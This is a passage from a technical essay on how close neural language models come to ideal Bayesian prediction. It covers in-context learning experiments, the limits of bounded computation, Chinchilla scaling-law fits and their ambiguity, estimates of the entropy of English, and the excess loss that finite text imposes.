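These results concern what a network could compute with some setting of its parameters. Researchers can test whether training finds such a setting by using artificial data for which they know the Bayesian answer. They usually train a transformer on many small tasks from a known distribution, freeze its parameters, and then show it a few examples of a new task in its prompt.

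*In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (2025) compared a transformer with a Bayesian reference predictor on regression tasks from several families, where a formula gives the exact Bayesian prediction. The difference between the two shrank quickly as the prompt grew and had essentially vanished after three or four examples. *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (2025) describes earlier work in which large transformers made Bayes-optimal predictions for mixtures of bell curves and for some more complex mixtures. The researchers suspected that smaller transformers were using an approximation that needed less computation.

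For harder statistical models no formula exists, so Reuter and colleagues compared transformers with slow but accurate sampling methods. According to *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026), the transformers often matched or came close to these methods, and often stayed close when the test data differed from the training data. However, *Learning Source Structure* (2026) notes that other experiments found departures from the Bayesian rule outside the families of functions used in training.

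Finzi and colleagues trained a model on a task that requires two strategies at once. Each sequence had 512 symbols from an alphabet of eight, and the probabilities of the next symbol depended only on the current one. The model received these probabilities for some of the eight symbols and had to estimate the rest from the sequence. It first learned to use the given probabilities and later learned to estimate the missing ones, and its final loss matched the theoretical optimum.

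*Learning Universal Predictors* (2024) describes an attempt to approach Solomonoff induction by training networks on the output of randomly generated programs. It reports that such data can teach networks general prediction strategies. The programs had limited length and running time, so the exact answer was a computable mixture. Raising both limits would bring that mixture closer to Solomonoff's, but approximating it would take more computation.

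In most of these tasks, the Bayesian answer takes little computation to find or approximate. The hidden cells of rule 30 require much more, and networks reached the Bayesian answer there only with rapidly growing amounts of computation. Networks therefore seem to converge on the Bayesian answer when they have enough computation to find it, as one would expect of systems approaching a bounded optimum. This comparison can't be made for ordinary text because, as *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (2025) points out, nobody knows the true Bayesian answer.

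### Which limit applies, and to which theorems

For a fixed source, the best feasible predictor approaches the ideal one as compute grows without limit. Enough compute can handle any particular number of hidden cells, or a 256-bit seed. But at every finite level of compute, some sources have structure that the predictor can't detect and treats as noise. Wentworth's "eventually" is right about each source taken separately, but it doesn't follow that a network of any actual size will be close to the ideal on all of them. The bounded optimum therefore better describes where growing networks are heading, as Kulveit's informal argument about limited computation also suggested.

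Training may not reach even the bounded optimum, because it can fail to find a program that the network could easily run. Suppose a label depends on whether a hidden subset of the input bits contains an odd number of ones. A very short program can compute the label once the subset is known. But as Finzi and colleagues mention, a learner whose memory is small compared with the square of the number of input bits needs exponentially many examples to find the subset.

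Theorems that require coherent probabilities are the hardest to apply when computation is limited. Finzi and colleagues prove that an efficient model that can predict a one-way function's output from its input cannot also obey Bayes' theorem. If it did, its probabilities for the input, given the output, would invert the function. A bounded-optimal predictor of such data must therefore have inconsistent probabilities, even though no feasible competitor does better. This weakens the argument from coherence theorems that the strongest feasible systems must be ideal Bayesians.

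Theorems about near-ideal prediction survive if the gap is small enough. Li and Teng consider a predictor whose total expected loss is at most η bits above that of an exact Bayesian mixture. Averaged over sources according to their weights, the extra error in its predictions is only of order η. For a single source with weight w, the total excess loss can be as high as about

1.58 × (log₂(1/w) + η/w).

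If η is 0.1 and w is one in a thousand, the bound is about 174 bits, compared with 10 bits for the exact mixture. For Solomonoff's mixture, the η/w term roughly doubles with every bit added to the source's shortest program. Li and Teng show that losses of this order can occur by constructing a predictor that fails only after an opening sequence that is rare in the mixture but certain under one source. Giving that source more weight in training reduces the possible loss.

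But limited computation can make η itself large. Suppose one sequence in a thousand comes from the generator with the 256-bit seed. Over a million bits, any efficient predictor's total loss is on average about 1,000 bits above the mixture's, and the gap grows with the sequence's length. The gap per bit is only 0.001 bits, which would be hard to see on a loss curve.

The theorem by Richens and colleagues compares an agent with the best possible policy, regardless of how the agent computes. In a small world whose state is fully visible, an ordinary computer can find that policy, so a bounded agent can meet the theorem's condition. But if a goal requires opening a lock whose code is the input to a one-way function, and the agent sees only the function's output, the best possible policy opens the lock at once, while a bounded agent almost never does. The bounded agent's failure rate on that goal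 is close to 100 per cent, so the theorem gives no guarantee. Comparing agents with the best feasible policy would avoid this problem but would require a new proof.

Cao and Vempala's theorem still holds when computation is bounded, because the models and tests in it are already bounded. If the data come from a secure pseudorandom generator, a model can pass all those tests by outputting random bits. The guarantee is enough if the people or programs examining the text are also bounded, but it doesn't imply that the model has found the process that generated the data.

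## The compute cost of closing the remaining loss gap

Scaling laws give a rough estimate of how far a language model is from the lowest loss it could reach, and of how much compute it would take to get closer. Both estimates depend on the constants in the formula L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β, for which there are two well-known sets of values:

| Fit | E | A | α | B | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 1.6934 | 406.4 | 0.3392 | 410.7 | 0.2849 |
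| Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.8172 | 482.01 | 0.3478 | 2,085.43 | 0.3658 |

Besiroglu and colleagues did not have the original measurements, so they reconstructed 240 of them from a published chart, reading each model's loss from the colour of its dot, and fitted the formula again. Their constants describe these points better than the original ones. The original team confirmed that this was because its fitting software had stopped before finding the best values. The old constants implied that a developer should use about 70 training tokens per parameter, yet Hoffmann and colleagues had trained their own 70-billion-parameter model, Chinchilla, on 20 tokens per parameter. The new constants imply about 20, which is consistent with Chinchilla, but they are still uncertain, with standard errors of 0.03 for E and 0.02 for each exponent.

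### How the gap shrinks with compute

Training takes about 6 arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, so the compute C is roughly 6ND. With a fixed budget, a larger model means less data. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) derives the best split by substituting D = C/(6N) into the loss formula and differentiating. At the best split,

α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β.

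The two shrinking terms therefore stay in the same proportion at every budget, and halving the gap means halving both. With the constants of Besiroglu and colleagues, this takes 7.3 times as many parameters and 6.7 times as many tokens, or about 49 times the compute. With those of Hoffmann and colleagues, it takes 7.7 times as many parameters and 11.4 times as many tokens, or about 88 times the compute. In general, the gap is proportional to

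C^(−γ), where γ = αβ/(α + β).

The exponent γ is about 0.18 on the newer fit and 0.15 on the older one. Cutting the gap to a tenth of its size takes roughly 400,000 times the compute on the newer fit and 3 million times on the older one.

These exponents describe the gap, not the total loss. For GPT-3, OpenAI used a formula without a floor, in which total loss is proportional to C^(−0.048). Under that formula, halving the total loss would take about 2 million times the compute. The exponent is small partly because much of the total loss can never be removed. Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026) warn in *On the origin of neural scaling laws* that leaving out the floor can make a fitted exponent less than half of what it should be.

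### From Chinchilla to the largest models of 2026

Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. On the older fit, its limited size adds 0.085 nats per token to its loss and its limited data adds 0.142, so its loss is 0.23 nats above the floor. (The rounded constants in the main text of the original paper give 0.25.) On the newer fit, the two terms are 0.081 and 0.075, for a gap of 0.16.

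Much larger training runs have followed. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development, lists Grok 4 as the largest known run, at about 5 × 10^26 operations. *Quanti calcoli servono per far funzionare l'intelligenza artificiale* (Bhatia, 2026) gives a newer estimate of nearly 10^27 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The table below applies the two fits to budgets of this size. Except in the row for Chinchilla, it assumes the best split between model size and training data, which the named models may not have used. The last column gives the number of tokens a perfect judge would need to tell human text from the model's (explained below).

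| Training compute | Model or run of about this size | Gap, older fit (nats) | Gap, newer fit (nats) | Tokens for a perfect judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10^21 | GPT-2 | 0.47 | 0.37 | 10–13 |
| 6 × 10^23 | Chinchilla | 0.23 | 0.16 | 20–29 |
| 2 × 10^25 | GPT-4 | 0.13 | 0.08 | 36–56 |
| 10^27 | GPT-6 Astra | 0.07 | 0.04 | 65–111 |
| 3 × 10^29 | a very large run in 2030 | 0.03 | 0.015 | 157–306 |

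The last row comes from Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030*, which estimates that the data centre campuses under discussion for 2030 could support training runs of 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 operations. Halving the loss gap of a model trained with 10^27 operations would take 5 × 10^28 or 9 × 10^28 operations, depending on the fit, so one more halving looks feasible. Epoch AI finds that training compute has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, and at that rate a halving takes between two and three years. Cutting the gap tenfold would take eight or nine years at the same rate, but the final run would need more than a thousand times the compute of the upper estimate for 2030.

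These figures are only illustrations. The models used for the fits had up to about 16 billion parameters and were trained on at most 500 billion tokens, so a run of 10^27 operations uses more than ten thousand times the compute of any of them. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found that the Chinchilla formula predicts the losses of larger models less accurately as the difference in compute grows. A run of 10^27 operations would also need 50 to 140 trillion tokens of suitable text. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* counts the compute for the whole final training run, including later stages that train a model on objectives other than predicting text.

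### Newer fits and better algorithms

Barkeshli and colleagues doubt that the formula has the right shape. They argue that it often fits measured losses much worse than other methods do and has little theoretical support. They prefer to fit separate curves for size and data, each with its own floor, and to use a small neural network to estimate losses between measurements. For two-layer transformers trained on language, they found that loss falls with data at an exponent of about 0.5, which is steeper than either Chinchilla fit. That exponent can't simply replace β in the calculation above, because it describes how networks of a fixed size approach the floor for that size.

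Better algorithms can narrow the gap by making each operation more effective or by raising the exponents. If a new method makes each operation as effective as ten of the old ones, the gap falls by 30 per cent on the older fit and 34 per cent on the newer one, the same one-time gain as from ten times the compute. Raising the exponents would help far more in the long run. If α and β both rose to 0.5, for example, each halving of the gap would take only 16 times the compute. Barkeshli and colleagues think that a better understanding of what sets the exponents might show how far developers can raise them. They also report preliminary evidence that maximal update parameterisation, a way of setting a network's initial weights and learning rates according to its size, uses parameters more efficiently.

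A different architecture could also lower E, if part of E comes from patterns that current transformers miss. In that case, these models are further from the true distribution of text than the gaps in the table indicate.

### From a loss gap to behaviour

Cao and Vempala's bound, an application of Pinsker's inequality, limits how much a test's flagging rates for real and generated text can differ. The limit is √(kδ/2) for k tokens and a gap of δ nats per token. For the 10^27 model, whose gap is about 0.04 nats on the newer fit, the limit for a single token is 14 percentage points on that fit and 19 on the older one. It reaches 100 per cent after 48 tokens on the newer fit and 28 on the older one, and beyond that the bound guarantees nothing. A gap of 0.0002 nats would keep the difference within ten points over 100 tokens, but reaching it would take about 10^13 times the compute on the newer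 fit and 3 × 10^16 times on the older one.

Pinsker's inequality gives only an upper limit, so a model might be much harder to detect than this suggests. A second calculation shows that, for an ideal judge, it would not be. Suppose the judge knows exactly how probable any passage is under human authorship and under the model. The judge starts with even odds and, after each token, multiplies the odds of human authorship by the ratio of the two probabilities. When the text really is human, the logarithm of the odds rises by an average of δ nats per token. Odds of 100 to 1 correspond to ln 100, or about 4.6 nats, so the judge needs about

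4.6/δ tokens.

For Chinchilla this is 20 to 29 tokens, roughly a sentence. For the 10^27 model it is 65 to 111 tokens, or a paragraph.

In 2023 Epoch AI published a forecasting method based on this quantity, called the Direct Approach. The idea is that if no judge could tell a model's scientific papers from a scientist's, the model could do the work of writing them. For a paper of 10,000 tokens, the gap would have to fall to about 0.00046 nats. That would take about 10^11 times the compute of the 10^27 model on the newer fit and 10^14 times on the older one.

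Real readers are far worse than the perfect judge at telling a model's text from a human's. If a reader needs 50 times as much text, the loss gap can be 50 times as large, and the extra compute falls to a factor of about 30 on the newer fit and 1,400 on the older one. The assumed skill of the judge therefore matters much more than the choice between the two fits. Being hard to tell from a human is also a stricter condition than being useful, since a model might do excellent work in a style that readers immediately recognize as a model's.

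### Two readings of the last fraction of a nat

These conversions don't show what a model still lacks. The writer Gwern argues in *The Scaling Hypothesis*, an essay about GPT-3, that "the last bits are deepest". A network that guesses characters at random has a loss of 8 bits per character. Learning how common each letter is brings this down to about 5, learning to spell brings it to 3 or 4, and learning associations between words brings it below 3. At about 2 bits, the network's sentences begin to make sense. Further progress is slow because the remaining errors are rare and depend on words that are far apart.

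Gwern gives the example sentence "Janelle ate some ice cream, because she likes sweet things like ice cream". A model that chose between "he" and "she" at random would have 1 bit of loss on that word, or 0.014 bits per character averaged over the sentence. A mistake such as having somebody alive and then, ten sentences later, dead without explanation adds less than 0.0001 bits per character. On this view, a model learns to reason about causes and other people's motives last, because those abilities affect so few characters.

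At about four characters per token, the estimated gap of the 10^27 model is 0.015 to 0.026 bits per character. This is slightly more than the loss added by guessing Janelle's pronoun, so the gap could include a fault that any reader would notice in every sentence.

Gwern also argues that training would produce general abilities instead of a longer list of memorised answers. A network can store a few thousand sums more easily than it can learn to add. But it can't store every sum that occurs on the internet, so with enough data, learning to add becomes the easier way to predict them. This explanation works best for problems that are numerous and related. Gwern concedes that when a problem is rare enough, there may be too few examples for a network to do better than memorise the answer.

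The opposite reading is that the remaining loss is mostly trivia, such as names, dates and the wording of obscure documents. Gwern once worried that a network might go on absorbing facts "without ever ascending to the higher planes of cognition", but dropped the worry after seeing what GPT-3 could do. Some evidence still supports this reading. *The Scaling Hypothesis* treats human performance, about 0.7 bits per character, as a level that a model could reach only through understanding. But Shlegeris and colleagues estimated that even GPT-2 small had a lower loss than people on the same web text, and Oh and Linzen attributed such advantages mostly to memory.

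A model can predict text better than people on average while doing worse on the few strings that require thought, if it gains more from memory elsewhere. Average loss is therefore a poor measure of depth. This doesn't refute Gwern, who imagines a model that predicts *every* string as well as a person does. Bhatia's comparison of three GPT models is a small example of the problem. Asked to continue a sentence about what Albert Einstein is known for, GPT-2 produced a fluent biography that said he attended university in Vienna and credited special relativity to Max Born. GPT-3.5, with about 500 times the training compute, got the facts right. The visible improvement is mostly in knowledge, although a single prompt like this could hardly reveal better reasoning.

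The remaining gap probably comes partly from recall and partly from inference. Researchers could estimate the proportions by sorting tokens by whether predicting them takes recall or inference, then measuring how fast the loss on each kind falls as models grow. The inference part matters more for theorems about agents, and the total gap gives almost no information about how large that part is.

### Rare skills and the origin of power laws

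One explanation of scaling laws implies that networks learn trivia and deep abilities together. The explanation, which Barkeshli and colleagues attribute to Michaud and others, is that a network has to learn many separate skills, whose importance to the loss follows a power law. Suppose the skill ranked k in frequency is needed on a share of tokens proportional to k^(−(1+s)), and that each skill reduces the loss by the same amount whenever it is needed. A network with room for n skills minimizes its loss by learning the n most common ones. The skills it lacks then add an amount of loss roughly proportional to n^(−s). If n grows in proportion to the number of parameters, loss follows a power law in size with exponent α = s, even though the network learns each individual skill abruptly.

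With α at about 0.35, a network would need about seven times as many skills to halve the part of its loss due to limited size. It would learn them in order of frequency, regardless of how deep or useful they were, so it would learn a common fact about a film star before a rare but important step in a proof.

This account also implies a value for the data exponent β. In its simplest version, a network needs the same number of examples to learn any skill. The number of skills it can learn from D tokens then grows as D^(1/(1+s)), so β should equal α/(1 + α). For the older Chinchilla fit this gives 0.25, not far from the fitted 0.28. For the newer and better fit it gives 0.26, several standard errors below the fitted 0.37. A version in which rarer skills need fewer examples could avoid this mismatch, but it would need independent evidence.

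Barkeshli and colleagues trained two-layer transformers to predict the next point in random walks on a random network of about 8,000 points joined by about 50,000 links. Every point has a similar number of links, so neither the network nor the walks contain a power law, and there is no long tail of rare skills to learn. The loss still fell as a power law, with an exponent of about 1.03 for model size and 0.75 for data. A power law in the loss is therefore not evidence of power laws in the data, though these may well matter for language, where word frequencies follow one.

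The task in this experiment is mainly to estimate a large table of probabilities. Even simple counting does this with an error that shrinks as a power law, since the expected excess loss is proportional to 1/D. Part of a language model's remaining gap could have the same source. Suppose "she poured a cup of" leads to "tea" half the time and to "coffee" and "milk" a quarter of the time each, but a model gives them probabilities of 38, 37 and 25 per cent. The model gives some probability to every possible continuation and the right probability to "milk", yet its excess loss is about 0.04 nats, as large as the whole estimated gap of the 10^27 model on the newer fit.

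## Whether the floor is known and the curves can be extrapolated

Estimates of how far a language model is from the lowest possible loss depend on a fitted floor, which researchers infer from models whose loss is still falling. Estimates of how much more scale would close the gap depend on extending the fitted curve far beyond those models. Both steps are less reliable than the small fitting errors suggest, although short-range forecasts have often been very accurate.

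### Curves that fit equally well

Suppose a family of models follows one of two curves, where C is training compute relative to the smallest run:

1.8 + 0.5 C^(−0.18) or 1.7 + 0.6 C^(−0.138).

| Compute | Loss with a floor of 1.8 | Loss with a floor of 1.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.300 | 2.300 |
| 10 | 2.130 | 2.137 |
| 100 | 2.018 | 2.018 |
| 10,000 | 1.895 | 1.868 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.842 | 1.789 |
| Unlimited | 1.8 | 1.7 |

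Between 1 and 100, the curves differ by less than 0.01 nats. An experimenter with runs in that range could hardly tell them apart, since the Chinchilla formula typically misses the losses in its own data by about 0.02 nats, judging by the mean squared error that Barkeshli and colleagues report. But reaching a loss of 1.85 takes 360,000 times the compute of the smallest run on one curve and 23,000 times on the other, and only one of the curves can reach a loss of 1.75.

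In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) found the same problem in four published sets of training runs, including the Chinchilla measurements and the runs behind Meta's Llama 3. They fitted the formula's five constants in the usual way, starting from a grid of 3,125 guesses, adjusting each until no small change improved the fit, and keeping the best result. They then searched for other constants that fitted the runs at least as well, and extrapolated these to 300 times the compute of the largest run. The most optimistic and most pessimistic fits differed by a factor of 14 to 146 in the compute needed to reach the same loss, depending on the data set.

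Part of this spread comes from poor searching. Mlodozeniec and Frei wrote an algorithm that divides the possible constants into boxes, calculates a limit on how good any fit in each box could be, and discards every box that cannot contain a better fit than the best found so far. Using it, they found that the standard procedure's fitting error was between 2 and 180 per cent above the minimum. Better searching would not remove the ambiguity, because on synthetic data they found two curves whose fitting errors were provably within 1 per cent of the minimum but which differed by a factor of 75 in the compute needed for a given loss. Proving equally tight limits on the forecasts for the four real data sets would have taken too much computation. Their analysis also leaves out random variation between training runs, which could add to the uncertainty.

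### A floor that moves with the formula

The two example curves have the same form, and changing the form can move the floor much further. The Chinchilla formula adds a term for model size to a term for data, which implies that extra data reduces the loss by the same amount whatever the size of the model. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, found that this is wrong for the runs they studied at Meta. Increasing size and data together lowered the loss by more than the two separate gains combined. They therefore added one constant, k, which couples the two terms:

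L = (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k + E.

With k = 1, this is the Chinchilla formula. Videau and colleagues fitted both versions to 134 runs of their own and to a published set of about 400 runs, holding out the largest runs as a test. The best value of k was between 0.31 and 0.45. Fitting k instead of fixing it at 1 lowered the estimated floor from 1.75 to 1.14 on their own runs and from 0.45 to 0.03 on the published runs.

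The new formula also gave better forecasts, at least on one data set. For three of Meta's own runs, well beyond the fitted range in both model size and data, the average error fell from 5.2 to 0.7 per cent. For seven such runs in the published set, it fell only from 2.5 to 2.3 per cent.

Videau and colleagues do not conclude that the floor is close to zero. A smaller k makes the predicted loss flatten more gradually, so a small k with a low floor can produce nearly the same curve as a large k with a high floor. None of their runs was large enough for the loss to level off. The data therefore determine the total loss but not how much of it would remain at infinite scale.

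The usual error estimates do not reveal this problem. When Videau and colleagues refitted each formula to different parts of the full data sets, E typically varied by 0.01 to 0.06, far less than the difference between the two formulas' estimates. Besiroglu and colleagues give a standard error of 0.03 for the Chinchilla floor, but that too is calculated on the assumption that the formula is correct.

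On the original Chinchilla measurements, k was much closer to 1 and the extra constant made little difference to accuracy, so that estimate of the floor may be more reliable. But the floor fell by a third on Meta's own runs, and an error of that proportion in the Chinchilla floor would be about 0.6 nats, roughly ten times the estimated gap of a model trained with 10^27 operations.

An error in the floor also distorts the exponent. Barkeshli and colleagues fitted a curve to six models from Pythia, an open series of language models trained on 300 billion tokens. Leaving out the floor nearly halved the exponent for model size and made the mean squared error almost ten times as large. They recommend estimating the floor and the exponent together, and warn that a power law plus a floor should not look like a straight line on a logarithmic plot of the total loss.

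The floor also depends on which networks the experimenter trains. Barkeshli and colleagues obtained a Chinchilla-style floor of 2.80 nats for two-layer transformers that could see only 100 tokens, compared with 1.82 for the Chinchilla data. The two experiments used different text, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but much of the difference probably comes from patterns that a shallow network with a short context cannot capture. A researcher who trained only such networks might mistake 2.80 for the entropy of text, and would not discover the error by making the layers wider.

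### Estimates of the entropy of English

An independent estimate of the entropy of text would show whether a fitted floor is right. In 1951 Claude Shannon asked people to guess the next character of a text from the characters before it, and used their success rates to bound the entropy. The usual summary of the result is about 1 bit per character, compared with 4.8 bits if all 26 letters and the space were equally likely. Shannon thought the entropy per character had nearly stopped falling once people could see about 100 characters.

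In 1990 Wolfgang Hilberg argued that Shannon's data fitted a continuing decline, with the entropy per character proportional to 1/√N when the reader has seen N characters. If that continued for ever, the entropy would fall to zero, and a reader with enough context could predict almost every character. Dębowski (2025), in *From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis*, states a weaker version of this conjecture, in which the total entropy of t tokens is roughly

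ht + At^β, with β between 0 and 1.

Here h is the entropy rate, the uncertainty per token that remains however much context the predictor has. The excess uncertainty above h falls in proportion to t^(β−1), where t is the context length. Hilberg estimated β at 0.5, but he relied on contexts of at most 100 characters. Later estimates, made by compressing much larger bodies of text, are about 0.8. A context 100 times as long cuts the excess to 10 per cent of its previous value if β is 0.5, but only to 40 per cent if β is 0.8.

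Dębowski describes an artificial source that shows how a predictor's loss can keep declining without approaching zero. Each token gives the number of a fact and whether that fact is true. The source picks facts at random, some far more often than others. The first time a fact appears, it adds one extra bit to the loss, because nothing earlier in the text gives the answer. Later appearances add no extra bit, because the answer never changes. New facts become rarer as the text goes on but never run out, so the loss declines as a power law forever. But it never approaches zero, because the choice of the next fact stays random.

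Researchers can use language models to repeat Shannon's experiment with much longer contexts. *Large language models and the entropy of English* (Scheibner, Smith and Bialek, 2026) measured the average loss at each position in web text, using four models with between 1 and 8 billion parameters. The loss per character was still falling at about 10,000 characters, with no sign of a plateau, and it fell much more slowly than Shannon's short contexts would have suggested. Beyond 1,000 characters, three of the four models agreed almost perfectly. Loss on Wikipedia articles was also still falling, while loss on poetry was higher and seemed to be levelling off.

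A model's loss is only an upper bound on the entropy, so the absence of a plateau might have been specific to these networks. Scheibner and colleagues therefore looked for long-range structure without using a model. They found small but significant correlations between characters thousands of positions apart, which suggests that distant text helps with prediction.

They consider two kinds of explanation. Distant parts of a text may depend on each other directly, or the predictor may gradually work out something that stays constant, such as the topic. They conclude that in the second case, the entropy of web text would have to be below half a bit per character for a predictor that already knew this constant. The newer Chinchilla floor is about 0.65 bits per character, assuming four characters per token. The two figures come from different text, but they illustrate how a floor fitted to models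 with one context length could be too high for models with a longer one.

Zhong, Sivan and colleagues (2026) obtained a figure closer to Shannon's in *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language*. They measured the loss of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 on 925 Reddit stories, the longest about 2,500 tokens. The average loss was 2.56 nats per token, or between 0.9 and 1.2 bits per character at three to four characters per token.

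Zhong and colleagues also derived a similar number without using the words of the stories. In their theory, a text splits at random positions into up to four chunks, and each chunk splits again until only single tokens remain. The entropy of the resulting trees is about 2.5 nats per token. This agreement does not confirm that 2.5 nats is the floor, because a better model might have a loss well below 2.56 on the same stories, and the theoretical figure would not change. The team found lower values for children's stories, which they explain by allowing fewer chunks at each split, and higher values for poetry, which they explain by allowing more.

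"The entropy of English" is therefore not a single number, since it depends on the population of documents as well as the context. Barkeshli and colleagues point out that it also has no intrinsic definition, because no true generative model exists to fix the probabilities. Even for a fixed population and context, a language model's loss gives only an upper bound on the entropy.

### Repeated sequences in human and generated text

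Researchers can also compare generated text with human text directly, without knowing the entropy of either. *Repeated Sequences Reveal Gaps between Large Language Models and Natural Language* (Tanaka-Ishii, 2026) counts how often strings of a given length recur within a text. For example, "banana" contains five two-letter strings (ba, an, na, an, na), of which three are distinct and two are repeats. Tanaka-Ishii uses these counts to estimate how quickly the variety of strings grows with their length, and summarises this growth in an exponent. The exponent is lower for texts that mostly recombine their own earlier material.

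For each of four OpenAI models, the experiment compared 100 long texts by the model with 100 human texts of similar length from Project Gutenberg, a library of free books. The average exponent for human texts was about the same at 35,000 characters as at 600,000. The models' average did not converge on the human level as the models got stronger. It rose from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5, and was well above the human level for both GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini.

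This is only weak evidence about the limit of prediction, because OpenAI trains its chat models further after they learn to predict text, and that training may have changed how they reuse material. The result is also compatible with a very small loss gap. For a text of 600,000 characters, or about 150,000 tokens, the gap must be no more than about 0.0000001 nats per token for Cao and Vempala's bound to guarantee that a test's flagging rates are within ten percentage points of each other.

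The experiment also does not settle Hilberg's question. Tanaka-Ishii says it is still open whether the entropy rate of natural language is above zero. Over the lengths available, power-law growth is hard to distinguish from slower, logarithmic growth, and the evidence from longer human texts increasingly favours the latter.

### Forecasts that held

The case for extrapolating the curves rests mainly on how accurate past predictions have been. *Predict before you train* (2026) fitted a scaling law to networks trained on particle physics data, covering 136 combinations of model size and compute. It then used the law to predict the losses of five models trained afterwards, with up to 113 times the compute of the largest run in the fit. The average error was 0.26 per cent and the largest was 0.66 per cent.

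For language models, the best example is Delphi, a set of models from an open research project called Marin. According to the Marin Community's *delphi-3e20-6.7Bparams-7Btokens*, the documentation for one of these models, the team registered a forecast for its largest run before seeing the result, so it could not choose a curve to suit the outcome. The run used 10^23 operations, about 300 times the compute used for the forecast, and its final loss was within 0.2 per cent of the prediction. The newer Chinchilla fit gives a loss of about 2.03 nats for a run of this size, so an error of 0.2 per cent is 0.004 nats, about the reduction in loss that 11 per cent more compute would bring.

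The smaller Delphi runs are also among the four data sets in which Mlodozeniec and Frei found such ambiguous fits. The two results are compatible, partly because small differences in loss correspond to large differences in compute. At 10,000 times the compute of the smallest run, the two example curves differ by 1.4 per cent in loss, but the curve with the higher floor reaches the other's loss at that point only with about six times as much compute.

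Forecast accuracy also depends on the method. *Meta Models* (2026) compares several methods on the seven largest Delphi runs. The team's own forecast was off by 0.018 nats on average, while a plain Chinchilla fit to the smaller runs was off by 0.149 nats. Correcting the Chinchilla fit with a general-purpose statistical model reduced the average error to 0.009 nats, although the error on the largest run was 0.032.

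*Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* found that the Chinchilla formula loses accuracy when extrapolated far beyond the runs it was fitted to. The paper proposes an alternative that treats training as a series of noisy steps down a quadratic surface. In experiments with models of up to 2 billion parameters, this alternative predicted losses better than the Chinchilla formula at up to 1,000 times the compute of the fitted runs.

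### From a forecast to a claim about the limit

This record supports forecasts over two or three orders of magnitude in compute if the developer keeps the same kind of model, data and training method. Zhao and Ren (2026), in *Foundations of the Scaling Law*, explain that an exponent describes one family of models over the range of the fit. A forecast's uncertainty grows with the logarithm of its distance from that range, and changing the data or optimisation can change the curve itself. Halving the loss gap takes roughly 50 to 90 times the compute, so one more halving is within the distance over which forecasts have succeeded, but a tenfold reduction is far outside it.

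For scaling to lead to the ideal predictor, the formula must do more than forecast accurately. It must keep the right shape all the way to infinity, because curves that are indistinguishable over the measured range can have different floors. The floor must also equal the entropy of text, and it would be higher than that if every network in the family missed the same pattern.

The trend must also continue without a change of regime. Zhao and Ren describe the power law as the middle stretch of a longer curve. The curve begins with a plateau, where the model does little better than its best initial guess, and ends at the floor. New kinds of solution can also interrupt the middle stretch. For example, a curve fitted to small budgets would not have predicted the point at which Finzi and colleagues' step-by-step model overtook the direct one.

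Wentworth predicts a change of this kind when he argues that networks will eventually drop everyday concepts. Supporters of his view therefore can't treat the smooth curves of present models as direct evidence of what happens after the change, nor can critics use them to show that it will never come.

Even a perfect forecast of a model's loss would not tell us the gap between that loss and the entropy of the text. Suppose we correctly forecast that a future model's loss will be 1.86 nats per token. If the entropy of the text is 1.82, the gap is 0.04, and a perfect judge needs about 115 tokens to be 99 per cent sure that human text did not come from the model. If the entropy is 1.2, the gap is 0.66, and the judge needs only seven tokens. Cao and Vempala's theorem depends on this gap, so forecasting the loss accurately is not enough to determine how much the theorem guarantees.

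Researchers could test the method for estimating the floor on text whose entropy they know. They could generate a large body of text with one language model and estimate the text's entropy from the probabilities the model assigned to it. They could then train smaller networks of various sizes on the text, fit a scaling law, and compare the fitted floor with the known entropy. The experiment looks practical because Barkeshli and colleagues have already trained networks on text from small transformers. A close match would support using fitted floors for human text, although human text may contain long-range structure that the generating model never learned to produce.

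## Whether finite text stops the approach to the optimum

A fitted floor describes a network with unlimited size and data, but people have written only a finite amount of text. A learner cannot recover the exact probabilities behind a finite sample even with unlimited computation, so the supply of text also limits how close a network can get to the optimum.

### The excess loss of a perfect learner

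Suppose a coin lands heads 70 per cent of the time. Someone who knows this has an average loss of 0.611 nats per toss, which is the coin's entropy. A Bayesian learner who starts out thinking that every bias is equally likely has to estimate the bias from the tosses. If p is the true probability of heads, the estimate after n tosses is typically off by about √(p(1 − p)/n). A small error ε costs about ε²/(2p(1 − p)) in KL divergence. Putting the typical error in place of ε makes p cancel, so the expected excess loss on the next toss is about

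1/(2n) nats.

After 100 tosses, the estimate is typically off by 4.6 percentage points, which raises the loss by 0.005 nats per toss. No other way of using the same 100 tosses gives a lower loss, averaged over all possible coins. Halving this excess loss takes twice as many tosses.

Text contains far more to learn than one bias. A simple example is a language with a million contexts, each followed by one of two words with its own fixed probability. Once every context has occurred many times, each adds about 1/(2n) nats to the average loss after n tokens. Rare contexts add as much as common ones because the learner's estimates for them are worse but needed less often. After 100 million tokens, the total excess loss is about 0.005 nats per token. In real text, new contexts keep appearing, which is one reason the excess falls much more slowly than 1/n.

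The best predictor given a corpus therefore differs from the best predictor given the true distribution. The best predictor given a corpus also depends on what the learner assumes beforehand. If a second learner knows that the mint makes only two kinds of coin, one that lands heads 70 per cent of the time and one that lands heads 30 per cent of the time, 100 tosses almost always identify the coin, and the excess practically disappears.

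A shortage of text affects some in-the-limit arguments more than others. An exact Bayesian with too little data still reasons ideally from the evidence it has, so claims about how ideal reasoners use evidence may still hold. But the shortage keeps the loss gap from closing, which weakens Cao and Vempala's guarantee.

### The supply of human text

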